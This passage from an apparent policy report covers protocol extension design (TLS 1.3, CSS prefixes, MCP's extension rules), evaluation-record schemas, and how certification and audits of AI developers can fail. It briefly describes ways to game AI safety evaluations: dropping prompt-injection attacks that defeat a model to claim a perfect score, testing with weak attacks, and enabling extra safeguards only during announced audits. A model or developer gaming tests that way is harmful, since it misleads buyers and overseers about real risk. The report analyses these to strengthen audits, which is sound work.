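MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI could together take a large share of its users. They can credibly threaten to leave, which probably restrains Anthropic more than the foundation's board does. The Apache licence also grants rights to contributors' patents, which guards against a contributor repeating what Rambus did with technology it contributed. But the licence was designed for code, and it may give less protection to a company that writes new software from the specification alone.

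An open licence lets a developer copy a shared prompt injection test, remove the attacks that defeat its model and publish a perfect score. So the standard's owner should also keep control of the test's name, as Sun did with Java, and let only those who run the full test use the name.

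## How extension processes work

Users' needs change, and if a standard provides no agreed way to extend it, software makers will add features privately. The Domain Name System was designed to accept new types of record, but much of the software that handled lookups could not process unfamiliar types. Engineers working to prevent forged email put their data in TXT records, which were meant for general text, rather than wait years for upgrades. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170; Thomson and Pauly, 2021), written for the Internet Architecture Board, collects this case and others like it.

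An *extension* is an optional addition to a standard that leaves its core unchanged. A standard that allows extensions needs rules for naming them, for how software should handle ones it does not recognize, and for moving them into the core or retiring them. These rules mainly prevent accidental conflicts and do little to stop a dominant company from adding incompatible features on purpose, as Microsoft did with its browser.

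### Naming

In 1975 Brian Harvey suggested that private commands in FTP, an early protocol for moving files, should start with the letter X. Email adopted the same convention in 1982, and HTTP, the web's basic protocol, followed. A programmer could invent a header called "X-Priority" without asking anyone, and it would never clash with an official name.

The "X-" convention caused trouble when a private name became popular. Early web software used "x-gzip" to label compressed data, and the official name later became "gzip". Older programs recognized only "x-gzip", so newer ones had to accept both names indefinitely. The X marked a name's status when it was invented, but too much software relied on the name to change it if that status changed. *Deprecating the "X-" Prefix and Similar Constructs in Application Protocols* (RFC 6648; Saint-Andre, Crocker and Nottingham, 2012) ended the practice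 for new names in IETF protocols.

Saint-Andre and colleagues advise inventors to assume that any name may become public and to choose a meaningful one that nobody is using. They advise standards bodies to keep an open registry with simple rules, which may list provisional names separately from permanent ones. People originally used the "X-" prefix because official names seemed hard to get, and easy registration removes that reason. If a name is very unlikely to become standard, a company can include its own domain name in it, as in "com.example.foo". Only one party owns each domain, so two companies will not pick the same name by accident.

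Clashes are more likely when extensions use numbers as identifiers. RSA's BSAFE encryption library used the number 40 for an experimental feature of TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic. The designers of TLS 1.3, the newest version, later gave 40 to a different feature. *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2017) reports that when Chrome began offering TLS 1.3, the settings pages of some Canon printers that used BSAFE stopped working. Canon planned an update, but few people update their printers. The designers then moved their feature to another number.

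### Unknown items

A program that receives a message containing an item it doesn't recognize can ignore the item or reject the whole message. Email programs and web servers generally ignore unknown headers, so engineers have had little trouble adding new ones. SIP, the protocol that sets up internet phone calls, has similar headers, but many networks route calls through devices that drop headers they don't recognize. New SIP features therefore spread only as operators upgrade those devices.

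Rejecting messages from other versions can also work. The first version of SNMP, a protocol for monitoring network equipment, required devices to discard any message with a different version number. Devices did so, and later versions spread without much difficulty. Thomson and Pauly say this worked because the rule was clear and simple.

Whether software should ignore an extension it does not recognise also depends on what the extension does. A program loses little by ignoring an extra comment, but it may go badly wrong if it ignores something that changes the meaning of everything else. Each extension in an HTTPS certificate is marked as critical or non-critical, and software must reject a certificate with a critical extension it does not recognise. One such extension limits an issuer to names under a particular domain, such as a company's own. Software that ignored the limit would trust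 certificates the issuer had no right to create.

### Negotiation and the TLS 1.3 failures

Two programs in direct contact can agree on which version of a protocol to use. In older versions of TLS, the browser sends the number of the newest version it supports, and the server replies with the newest version that both support. A server that supports only versions up to TLS 1.2 should answer an offer of 1.3 with 1.2. Some servers closed the connection instead. Their owners had no reason to notice the mistake, because it had no effect until a newer version existed.

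Sullivan's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* describes how the same fault had appeared when browsers introduced TLS 1.2. Most browsers retried with older and older versions until a connection worked. An attacker on the network could fake the failures and push both sides down to SSL 3.0, the protocol that TLS had replaced. In October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that used a weakness in SSL 3.0 to reveal encrypted data. Firefox stopped retrying in 2015 and Chrome in 2016.

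The designers of TLS 1.3 assumed that server owners had learned from this. In 2016, internet scans showed that some servers still rejected the new version number, with failure rates above 3% in many measurements. The designers then abandoned the old mechanism. A browser's first message is now labelled TLS 1.2, and it includes an extension, ignored by older servers, that lists the versions the browser actually supports.

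That fixed most servers but not the middleboxes, devices that companies and mobile networks install to inspect internet traffic. Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some users in February 2017, and far more connections failed than expected. TLS 1.3 had dropped several fields that no longer did anything, and some middleboxes treated connections without them as faulty. Kyle Nekritz, an engineer at Facebook, suggested making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2, so the designers put the fields back.

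| Share of tests that failed | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3, original form | TLS 1.3, disguised as 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome connecting to Gmail, early trial | 1.7% | 7.7% | – |
| Firefox connecting to Cloudflare, early trial | 2.2% | 3.9% | – |
| Chrome, later experiment | 1.4% | – | 1.2% |
| Firefox, November to December 2017 | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The last row is the best evidence that the disguise worked. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) describes a test on about 160,000 Firefox beta users in which every browser tried all three variants five times in shuffled order, so differences between users or networks cannot explain the gap. The size of the original problem is less certain. *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017) reports extra failures ranging from almost none at Facebook to about 1.5% for Firefox and 3.4% for Chrome, measured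 with different methods and different mixes of home, office and mobile users.

Browser makers could not accept even one extra failed connection in a hundred, because the people affected would see websites stop working after an update. Once TLS 1.3 had been disguised as the older TLS 1.2, Chrome and Firefox turned it on for everyone in 2018. Its share of connections to Cloudflare rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to 5–6% the next year, and by August 2019 it carried 30% of Chrome's connections, according to the IETF.

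### Keeping extension points in use

Programmers test their software against the traffic they see, so if a protocol field never changes, some of them will write code that depends on the field staying the same. Engineers call this *ossification*. Adam Langley, a Google cryptographer, compared TLS version negotiation to a door hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door.

Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, describes a way to keep TLS open to new features. The IETF reserved a set of values that will never stand for a real feature. A browser adds some of them, chosen at random, to the list of features it offers. A correct server ignores them, as it must ignore any unknown value. A faulty server fails while its programmers are still testing it, rather than years later when a real feature arrives. The browser should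 not retry without the dummy values, because that would hide the fault.

GREASE tests whether software tolerates an unknown item but not whether it would handle a real new one. It does not suit TLS's old version negotiation, in which a browser sends a single version number instead of a list. It would also not have caught the Canon printers, which failed only on the number 40. Thomson and Pauly consider GREASE only partly proven, even for TLS, and prefer real use. Email, for example, cannot deliver a message without header fields, and people keep inventing new ones, so every mail program constantly has to ignore headers it doesn't recognize.

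They also recommend having a few general extension points that people use often instead of many specialised ones, because an extension point that goes unused can become unusable. In TLS, for example, a browser uses one extension to tell a server which website it wants, and the designers left room for kinds of name other than domain names. Nobody ever standardised another kind, and engineers have given up on using that field because so many programs now mishandle it. The designers of IPv4 likewise reserved one-sixteenth of all addresses for the future without saying what for, and those addresses remain unusable as a result.

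An extension that fails harmlessly is much easier to introduce. Multipath TCP lets one connection use two networks at once, such as Wi-Fi and mobile data, and if a device along the path blocks the extension, the connection continues as normal. TCP Fast Open, which shortens the start of a connection, needed nearly every network to accept it, and the very few that didn't were enough to prevent its deployment.

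### Promotion, and how "-webkit-" became permanent

A successful extension eventually needs a way into the core standard. Web browsers had a plan for this, but it went wrong. CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, let browser makers try out unfinished features under a prefix that identified the browser or its engine, such as "-moz-" for Firefox or "-webkit-" for the engine behind Safari and, at the time, Chrome. Browser makers were supposed to drop the prefix once a feature was finished.

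Developers building pages for phones often wrote only the "-webkit-" version, since the most popular phones used that engine. Mozilla's *CSS vendor-prefix compatibility* reports a crawl of 30,087 sites as a mobile WebKit browser would see them. Of the 1,245 sites that used animated transitions, 336 (27%) used only the "-webkit-" names and would have shown no transitions in Firefox. Those 336 were about 1% of all the sites, but users of other browsers could see that pages looked worse.

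Each rival would have gained users by copying the "-webkit-" prefix, but copying it would also have shown developers that they could keep using it. Mozilla called this a prisoner's dilemma. In May 2010 Microsoft announced support for one "-webkit-" name and withdrew it a day later after complaints. In February 2012 Microsoft, Mozilla and Opera were all considering copying some of these names, according to minutes excerpted in *Browser Makers Caving to Vendor Prefix Misuse* (Roselli, 2012). Opera tried it that April. Mozilla found in experiments that copying fixed very few sites and damaged others, and thought Firefox was very unlikely to follow.

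Mozilla changed its mind about copying "-webkit-" property names. SitePoint's *its time to rethink vendor prefixes in css* reported that Firefox would copy a set of them in April or May 2016, after Microsoft's Edge browser had already done so. WHATWG's *Compatibility* standard now requires every browser to accept more than 50 of these names as alternatives to the official ones, though the meanings don't always match exactly. The WHATWG notes that "-webkit-background-size" is not an exact equivalent of "background-size", and in August 2025 Pieters (2025) was still listing live pages that used the old name.

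CSS vendor prefixes repeated the history of "x-gzip" on a larger scale. Prefixed experimental features also worked for every visitor to every site, so developers could depend on them before anyone had settled what they should do. According to the CSS Working Group's *vendor prefixes* page, the group discussed the issue at length but never wrote down a conclusion about when to use prefixes or when to drop them.

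Prefixes warned people that a feature might change but did not stop them from relying on it. Browser makers found a better method. From 2013 Mozilla put some unfinished features behind settings that are off unless a user turns them on, according to CSS-Tricks, and in 2016 WebKit's developers also stopped releasing experiments under prefixes. Developers can still try a feature that is off by default and report problems, but they cannot build a public site on it because ordinary visitors do not have it turned on.

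### Retirement

Removing something from a standard is harder than adding it, because somebody usually still depends on it. Some old DNS servers could not handle the system's main extension mechanism, so lookup software had long retried failed queries without it. This workaround kept the faulty servers working, so their owners had no reason to repair them. In 2019, DNS engineers agreed on a date, called DNS Flag Day, when software makers dropped the workaround together. Thomson and Pauly describe the coordination as enormous. A small number of servers became unreachable to most users.

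No single software maker could easily have done this without losing customers. A published retirement rule partly serves the same purpose by giving everyone advance notice of how long they have.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

MCP already had extensions, but with little structure around them. During 2026 the project gave them a fuller set of rules, which address many of these failures. Model Context Protocol's *Extensions Overview* describes three kinds:

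| Kind | Who can create one | How others recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party | Anyone | Name starts with the creator's own domain, reversed, as in "com.example/my-extension" |
| Experimental | A working group or interest group within the project | Label in its documentation and package name; the Core Maintainers can archive or remove it |
| Official | The project, after review | Name starts with "io.modelcontextprotocol" |

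An extension becomes official in five steps:

1. **Proposal.** Its authors submit a formal proposal to the project.
2. **Implementation.** They build at least one working version in one of the project's official software kits. The Core Maintainers will not review the proposal without it.
3. **Review.** The Core Maintainers decide whether to accept it.
4. **Publication.** The authors add the specification to the project's collection of extensions.
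5. **Adoption.** Other developers may then support it, but none of them has to.

Requiring working code first probably filters out ideas that look good only on paper, but it also favours authors with the resources to write that code. The Core Maintainers make the final decision, and Anthropic employs half of them, so a company that expects a refusal may prefer to remain a third party, which requires no permission.

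Every extension is off until a developer turns it on. Since July 2026, clients have declared in each request which extensions they support. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) illustrates this with a weather tool, which may offer a map if the client declares that it can display interactive screens and should otherwise return ordinary text. If an extension is essential, such as one that controls who may log in, the server may refuse requests from clients that don't support it. Because MCP allows a server either to continue without an extension or to refuse the request, the extension's authors should document which to expect.

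An extension's maintainers can update it without asking the Core Maintainers. If a change would break existing software, such as by renaming a field or adding a required one, the maintainers should try to handle it with a version setting. If they cannot, they must give the extension a new name, such as one ending in "-v2". Software that recognizes only the old name then treats the new version as unknown, which is safer than processing it incorrectly.

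The project also uses extensions to keep the core small. Tasks, a feature for long-running jobs, appeared in the 2025 core and is now an extension. *MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026) describes a rule that a core feature must be marked "deprecated" for at least 12 months before the project can remove it. Three features entered that stage in 2026, including Sampling, which let a tool request text from the client's AI model. Removing them will need a separate proposal. Jones, a vice president of the foundation that houses MCP, welcomes the narrower scope but accepts that dropping Sampling may make tools harder to move between AI providers.

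The rules are too new to have a track record. Their first real test will come when a widely used feature reaches the end of its 12 months and some large company has not finished replacing it.

### Every Eval Ever's three tests

Two programs using a protocol such as MCP can check which features the other supports, but someone writing a test record can't check with a reader who may open it years later. The schema for the record therefore has to settle in advance which fields exist and what each one means.

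Batzner and colleagues developed Every Eval Ever's schema with structured comments from about 40 researchers and informal ones from about 110. A proposed field had to pass three tests:

- At least one existing evaluation program or published result already reported it.
- Most contributors thought that readers needed it to interpret or reuse the score.
- Contributors expected that others would be able to report it in future.

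Fields that failed any test either stayed out or went into "additional_details", which holds anything else a contributor wants to record. The automatic check rejects any new field a contributor adds at the top level of a record. When the maintainers add a field, they publish a new version of the schema and leave old records unchanged.

The first test, like MCP's demand for working code, requires evidence of use before admission. The third is a forecast and can be wrong, since admitting a field to a schema does not ensure that anyone will fill it in. For example, the schema has a field for the online service that ran the model, but volunteers copying published results can rarely complete it.

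The overflow space works well as an extension point because the converters use it routinely. The lm-eval-harness converter uses it to store the number of worked examples given to the model before each question. Software that reads these records constantly encounters unfamiliar entries, much as mail programs do.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory tests whether its model can break into computer networks. The result depends on *elicitation*, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability by improving its instructions, giving it tools or training it not to refuse. A low score after one afternoon of this work is much weaker evidence that the model is harmless than a low score after three months, so the laboratory wants to record how much effort its evaluators made.

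**Private field.** The laboratory first puts the field in "additional_details", which requires no permission. It wants its rivals to use the field too, so it follows the advice in RFC 6648, picking a neutral name, "elicitation_effort", and asking the schema's maintainers to list it as provisional. MCP's rule for third parties would suggest a name containing the laboratory's domain, but rivals would be reluctant to put a competitor's name in their own records. If they did, the name could become as permanent as "-webkit-".

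**Shared experiment.** A second laboratory and an outside evaluator try the field and disagree about what "400 hours" means. One counted only people's time, while the other included time that an AI agent spent rewriting instructions. They replace the single entry with four: hours of human work, tools supplied, attempts per task, and whether the evaluators had switched off the model's refusals. Every Eval Ever's converter for Inspect AI already copies the available tools and limits from the log, but people have to enter the hours by hand, so that entry is the most likely to stay empty.

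**Admission.** The field now meets the first criterion, because three organisations report it. It should meet the second for tests of dangerous abilities but not for a general-knowledge exam, so the maintainers might ask for it only with dangerous-ability tests. The third criterion is the hardest to meet. Volunteers copying a published score do not know how many hours the laboratory spent, and a laboratory that knows may prefer not to report it if it made little effort.

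The maintainers add the four entries to the core standard as optional fields in a new version, so older records remain valid. A reader should treat a missing entry as "not stated", never as zero or a standard amount of effort.

When a provisional name is retired, software accepts both the old and new names for a period, perhaps a year, and then stops writing the old one. It must not treat the two as identical, because some early records counted machine time. Saint-Andre and colleagues warn against this kind of false match.

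During the change, some software will not know the new fields. Suppose two laboratories publish these records, and a hospital compares them with a program written the year before:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Network break-ins completed | 5% | 20% |
| Hours of human work on elicitation | 8 | 400 |
| Refusals switched off | No | Yes |
| What the older program displays | 5% | 20% |

The program ignores the fields it does not recognize, as most software should, and the hospital concludes that model A is much less dangerous. But model A may have refused most of the tasks, and an attacker who got around its refusals might succeed 40% of the time. Both records are accurate, but the hospital is misled because the ignored fields were conditions on the score rather than extra detail.

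The remedy is to let a record mark some entries as critical, as website certificates do. A program that does not recognise a critical entry would then have to withhold the score or show it with a warning. None of the nine top-level fields in Every Eval Ever's schema does this. "additional_details" cannot do it either, because programs can safely skip it only if nothing in it changes what the score means.

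Each critical mark makes older programs less useful, and a laboratory that disliked comparisons could mark trivial details as critical so that most software would not rank its models. The maintainers could prevent this by allowing the mark only on names in their registry. A program could also block only the comparison and still display the rest of the record.

The schema has to include the critical mark before anyone needs it, because a program that does not recognize critical entries will ignore both the mark and the entry. Programs also have to keep handling the mark correctly. The maintainers could borrow from GREASE and add a few dummy critical entries to the public test records, so that a program that displayed those scores without a warning would fail while its developers could still fix it.

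## Audits and certificates

A hospital buying an AI model seldom employs anyone who could rerun the developer's safety tests, so it is easier to ask whether an outside auditor has certified the developer. A *certificate* is an outside body's statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, so issuing one is a form of conformity assessment.

A buyer that demands a certificate saves money on its own review of the seller, whereas each buyer would rather leave it to others to demand published safety reports. Suppose 50 business customers would each spend $10,000 reviewing a software company before signing a contract. If a $60,000 certificate replaces half of that work, each customer saves $5,000, or $250,000 in total, and so has a reason to ask for it.

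Suppliers see the same advantage. In Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026), a Malaysian technology company announced its certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, and promised clients they could "entirely bypass" months-long vendor reviews. KPMG Canada (2026), which also advises clients on AI governance, explained its own certificate by saying that boards and regulators increasingly ask who is accountable for AI. Both statements are advertising, but they show what the companies expect to gain from a certificate.

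Demand for certificates can then spread along a supply chain. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on suppliers, so a certified bank has a reason to ask its software vendor for a certificate, and the vendor has a reason to ask the developer of the underlying model. Companies also use standards for other reasons. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes 861 responses, mostly from Europe and from smaller firms, in which quality and safety came ahead of supplier requirements as reasons for using standards.

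The buyer saves about as much from a lax audit as from a strict one. A purchasing manager who needs to show that somebody checked the supplier can do so equally easily with either certificate, particularly if any harm would fall on patients or the public.

### The chain behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The transatlantic policy think tank CEPA calls it AI's first global trust mark and lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certified companies.

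Private certifiers such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), not ISO itself, carry out the audits and issue the certificates. Accreditors, usually one per country, check that the certifiers are competent. The accreditors review one another through an international association called Global ACI, so that a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate issued in another.

| Role | Example | What it checks |
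|---|---|---|
| Standard writer | ISO and IEC | Nothing, since it only publishes the requirements |
| Certifier | BSI | Whether a company meets ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditor | UKAS in Britain, ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands | Whether a certifier is competent and impartial |
| Buyer | A bank or hospital | Whether the certificate is valid and covers the product on sale |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for certifiers. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). It covers the knowledge that auditors of AI need. It also has clauses on how long audits should take and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). IEC notes that accreditors can use it as a checklist.

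The rules for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, came after the first certificates. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, eight months before the rules were published. In January 2026 BSI became the first certifier that UKAS accredited for the standard, and by March BSI held accreditations from all three bodies in the table.

BSI (2026) wrote in April that only a small number of organisations were certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and Aventra Group put the worldwide total at fewer than 400 in October. Aventra's figure is a rough guide at best, because the company had just obtained a certificate and had an interest in making it sound rare. For comparison, GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports 1,611,729 for ISO 9001, the quality management standard,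 at the end of 2025. The 2025 survey was the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001, which will make the standard's growth easier to follow.

A buyer may also have trouble checking a certificate. Global ACI's predecessor set up a worldwide database and told certifiers to use it, but Germany's accreditor, DAkkS, does not enforce that rule. Its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns German certifiers that uploading their data may break accreditation law. A genuine German certificate might therefore be missing from the database, so a buyer could infer very little from its absence.

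### What the certificate leaves unexamined

A certificate applies to a defined part of a company. AWS's covers four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to models that other companies make. An auditor who approves how Amazon runs Bedrock has not tested those models. CEPA also points out that certification does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent people from misusing Claude.

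Suppose a developer's policy is to release a model only if fewer than 1% of prompt injections succeed. An auditor checking the company's management system against ISO/IEC 42001 would look for the policy, the name of the person who signed off, the test record and evidence that the company acted on any failure. If the company had tested with weak attacks, the model would pass easily and the paperwork would still be in order. A good auditor might ask how the company chose its attacks, but the standard sets no minimum strength for them.

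| | Audit of a management process | Test of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the company find and reduce risks in an orderly way? | How does this version behave under these conditions? |
| Evidence | Policies, records and interviews | The model's outputs |
| Becomes outdated when | The company stops following its procedures | The developer changes the model or its safeguards, or attackers find new methods |
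| Can miss | A weak test, run exactly as planned | Managers who overrule the testers |

A buyer needs both a management system certificate and model test results, which go out of date at different rates. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. A developer may release several models between audits while its certificate can remain valid, so a test result has to name the version tested.

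A buyer can narrow the gap by asking for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability. In that statement, the company lists the controls it applies and explains why it leaves out any others.

### The TRUSTe seal

In the late 1990s, websites began displaying seals from TRUSTe, which certified privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether the seal helped users find safer sites. A seal does so only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to hold it.

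Suppose 80% of suppliers are careful. If half of the careful suppliers and a tenth of the careless ones hold a badge, then 95% of badge holders are careful, so the badge helps buyers choose. But if the badge is easy to get, careless suppliers may want it more, because they have more need to reassure buyers. If 70% of them get it, and still only half of the careful ones do, then only 74% of badge holders are careful, and a buyer would do better to pick at random from all suppliers.

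Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. It gave each site's sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages that followed. It also used a separate virtual computer to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the lists of certified members.

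| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal, a stricter rival | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

About 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. The difference remained after Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity. It was smaller among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

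Edelman blamed weak checks and weak incentives. TRUSTe relied largely on sites' own accounts of their practices, and those sites paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Users had sent it 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and it decided that none required a site to change anything. Its early members included respectable companies that wanted to avoid regulation, and their reputation made the seal attractive to less trustworthy ones. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 as untrustworthy, but it gave that rating to 3.4% of the January 2006 members. Edelman had to judge the older members by their later behaviour, which makes this trend less certain.

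TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Sites could still be untrustworthy after this screening. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's seal mainly concerned privacy policies, so a site could keep its promises to TRUSTe and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But users probably did not read a "trust" seal so narrowly. Another reservation about the study is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it advertised.

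The evidence that stricter checks work better is weaker. BBBOnLine reviewed applicants in more detail, but its advantage was not statistically significant, and three bad sites are too few for a firm conclusion. Among sites with downloads or forms, its members did worse than others, though not significantly. Few sites chose its privacy seal, and BBBOnLine closed the programme to new applicants. A strict certifier can lose customers to a lax one when buyers cannot tell their badges apart.

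### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, certain factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and audit firms could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose their licences for false reports.

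Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories around two cities and randomly assigned about half to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
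3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors.

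A survey about six months after the last audits found that factories under the new system had also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties, up to losing their electricity supply.

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, a better-paid auditor could still invent the numbers. Even with rechecks, lenient auditors could still win customers by reputation if auditors were not randomly assigned.

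The low price of audits was a warning sign that outsiders could have noticed. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. A buyer could check an AI audit in the same way, by comparing its price with the cost of the computing and staff time the stated tests would need.

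### DigiNotar

Browser makers can put a company that issues website certificates out of business by no longer trusting its certificates. They did this to DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, in 2011. An intruder broke into its systems that summer and created more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed in July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it did not warn the public or the browser makers.

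A false Google certificate issued by DigiNotar was still working in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome. The browser detected the certificate because it had a built-in list of the issuers that Google really used. Investigators later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had probably received the certificate, which would have let an eavesdropper read their users' email. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists within days. The Dutch government had to replace the DigiNotar certificates on its own websites, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

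DigiNotar had passed outside audits against a European standard. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found outdated software on DigiNotar's public servers, no antivirus protection, and a weak password that gave access to all the machines that issued certificates. A hands-on attempt to break in would probably have exposed these faults.

An issuer's size can protect it from losing browser makers' trust. In March 2011 an intruder obtained nine false certificates through a partner of Comodo, a large issuer. Browser makers blocked the certificates but kept trusting Comodo, partly because it had reported the break-in promptly, but also because dropping it would have cut users off from many websites. When browser makers lost confidence in Symantec, another large issuer, they withdrew trust in stages over more than a year, starting in 2017.

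An issuer's customers have a reason to care about its standards, because their own certificates stop working if it is removed. ISO/IEC 42001 has a weaker version of this check. An accreditor can suspend a certifier, and a certifier can withdraw a certificate, but no software enforces the decision, so purchasing staff would have to notice it. If one certifier had approved most of the leading AI developers, buyers would find it as hard to drop as browsers found Comodo.

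### Auditing AI developers

ISO's general rules bar a certifier from advising a company on the management system it is certifying, which removes one conflict of interest. The company still chooses and pays the certifier, as the Gujarat factories did, and certifiers likewise choose and pay their accreditors. Accreditors observe some audits in progress, but auditors have reason to be more careful when they know they are being watched. The Gujarat engineers instead repeated readings that the auditor had already submitted.

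The question of who chooses and pays the auditor also applies to the six companies that have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. A pool like Gujarat's could work for them, with developers paying in a fixed fee and a neutral body assigning an auditor from a list of qualified firms. The difficulty is that few firms are qualified. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20 experts and leaders, who ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among security priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells tests and audits to AI laboratories and helped design the survey. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers looked for bias. With so few specialists, those best able to write the rules for audits will often be selling audits themselves.

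A tester chosen by the developer can still produce unflattering results, as Gray Swan's attacks on Anthropic's model showed. But the main weakness of this arrangement would be that the tester could leave out tests likely to embarrass the developer.

Rechecks should be easier for AI models than for factories, because pollution varies from day to day, whereas a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. If an auditor reports ten test results, three of them false, and a second team reruns two chosen at random, the team has a 53% chance of catching at least one false result. Over two such audits, the chance is 78%. The second team would need the same model version, settings and evaluation program.

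What an auditor can find depends on access. An auditor who sees only documents can check that a test took place. An auditor with the public version of a model can repeat the test, but may mistake refusals for a lack of ability. Only a version without refusals would show how dangerous the model could be, and only the company's internal records would show whether staff had raised concerns. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore includes deep, secure access to non-public information in its definition of an audit. This access also creates a risk for the developer, because thieves could steal sensitive material from the auditor.

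The Gujarat factories also knew when their auditors would visit, so they could run their pollution controls that day. A developer could similarly switch on extra safeguards for an announced test. An auditor can guard against this by sampling the service customers use, through an ordinary account and without notice, and comparing its behaviour with that of the copy the developer handed over.

Truthful audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the reports went to a regulator that punished the worst offenders. A confidential report to an AI developer's managers carries no such threat, however accurate it is. Publishing the full report could help attackers, but an auditor could keep the working attacks private and publish the model version, the tests, the access the auditor had, the number of serious failures and whether the developer fixed them. Edelman proposed that certifiers publish complaints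 about the sites they certify and face liability for negligent approvals. TRUSTe's terms, by contrast, forbade users to rely on its seal. A buyer of AI systems could check an auditor's report for a similar clause before relying heavily on the certificate.

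## What governments can do

Few governments have as much power over AI developers as Gujarat's regulator had over its factories, but they have milder ways to spread a standard. They can require it in their contracts, bring rivals together to write it, pay for its upkeep, give legal credit to companies that follow it, or persuade companies to promise to follow it. Governments have used all of these methods on technical standards, with very uneven results.

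### The OSI mandate

In the 1980s the US government had to choose between two families of network protocols. Universities and the Defense Department already used TCP/IP, the family that includes IPv4. Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was a newer design from ISO that many governments expected to replace TCP/IP. According to History of Computer Communications, in September 1986 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, brought together people from 19 government organisations to coordinate their purchases of OSI products. This effort produced a list of approved protocols called the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP.

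The government adopted GOSIP as a federal standard in February 1989 and began enforcing it in August 1990, as *GOSIP Overview* describes. From then on, agencies had to specify GOSIP when they bought new network products or services, or major upgrades.

The OSI purchasing rule had a reasonable aim, since agencies owned equipment from many makers that could not communicate. But TCP/IP already solved that problem for its users, with free code, and an agency that switched on OSI could reach few others. The rule also applied only to purchases, so agencies could buy OSI products and not use them. Tech Monitor reported in 1994 that, according to observers, agencies had left most of the OSI technology in its wrapping, though this is hearsay and not a count. Bradner (1994) likewise wrote that the people who had to make networks work had been "voting with their designs for quite a while".

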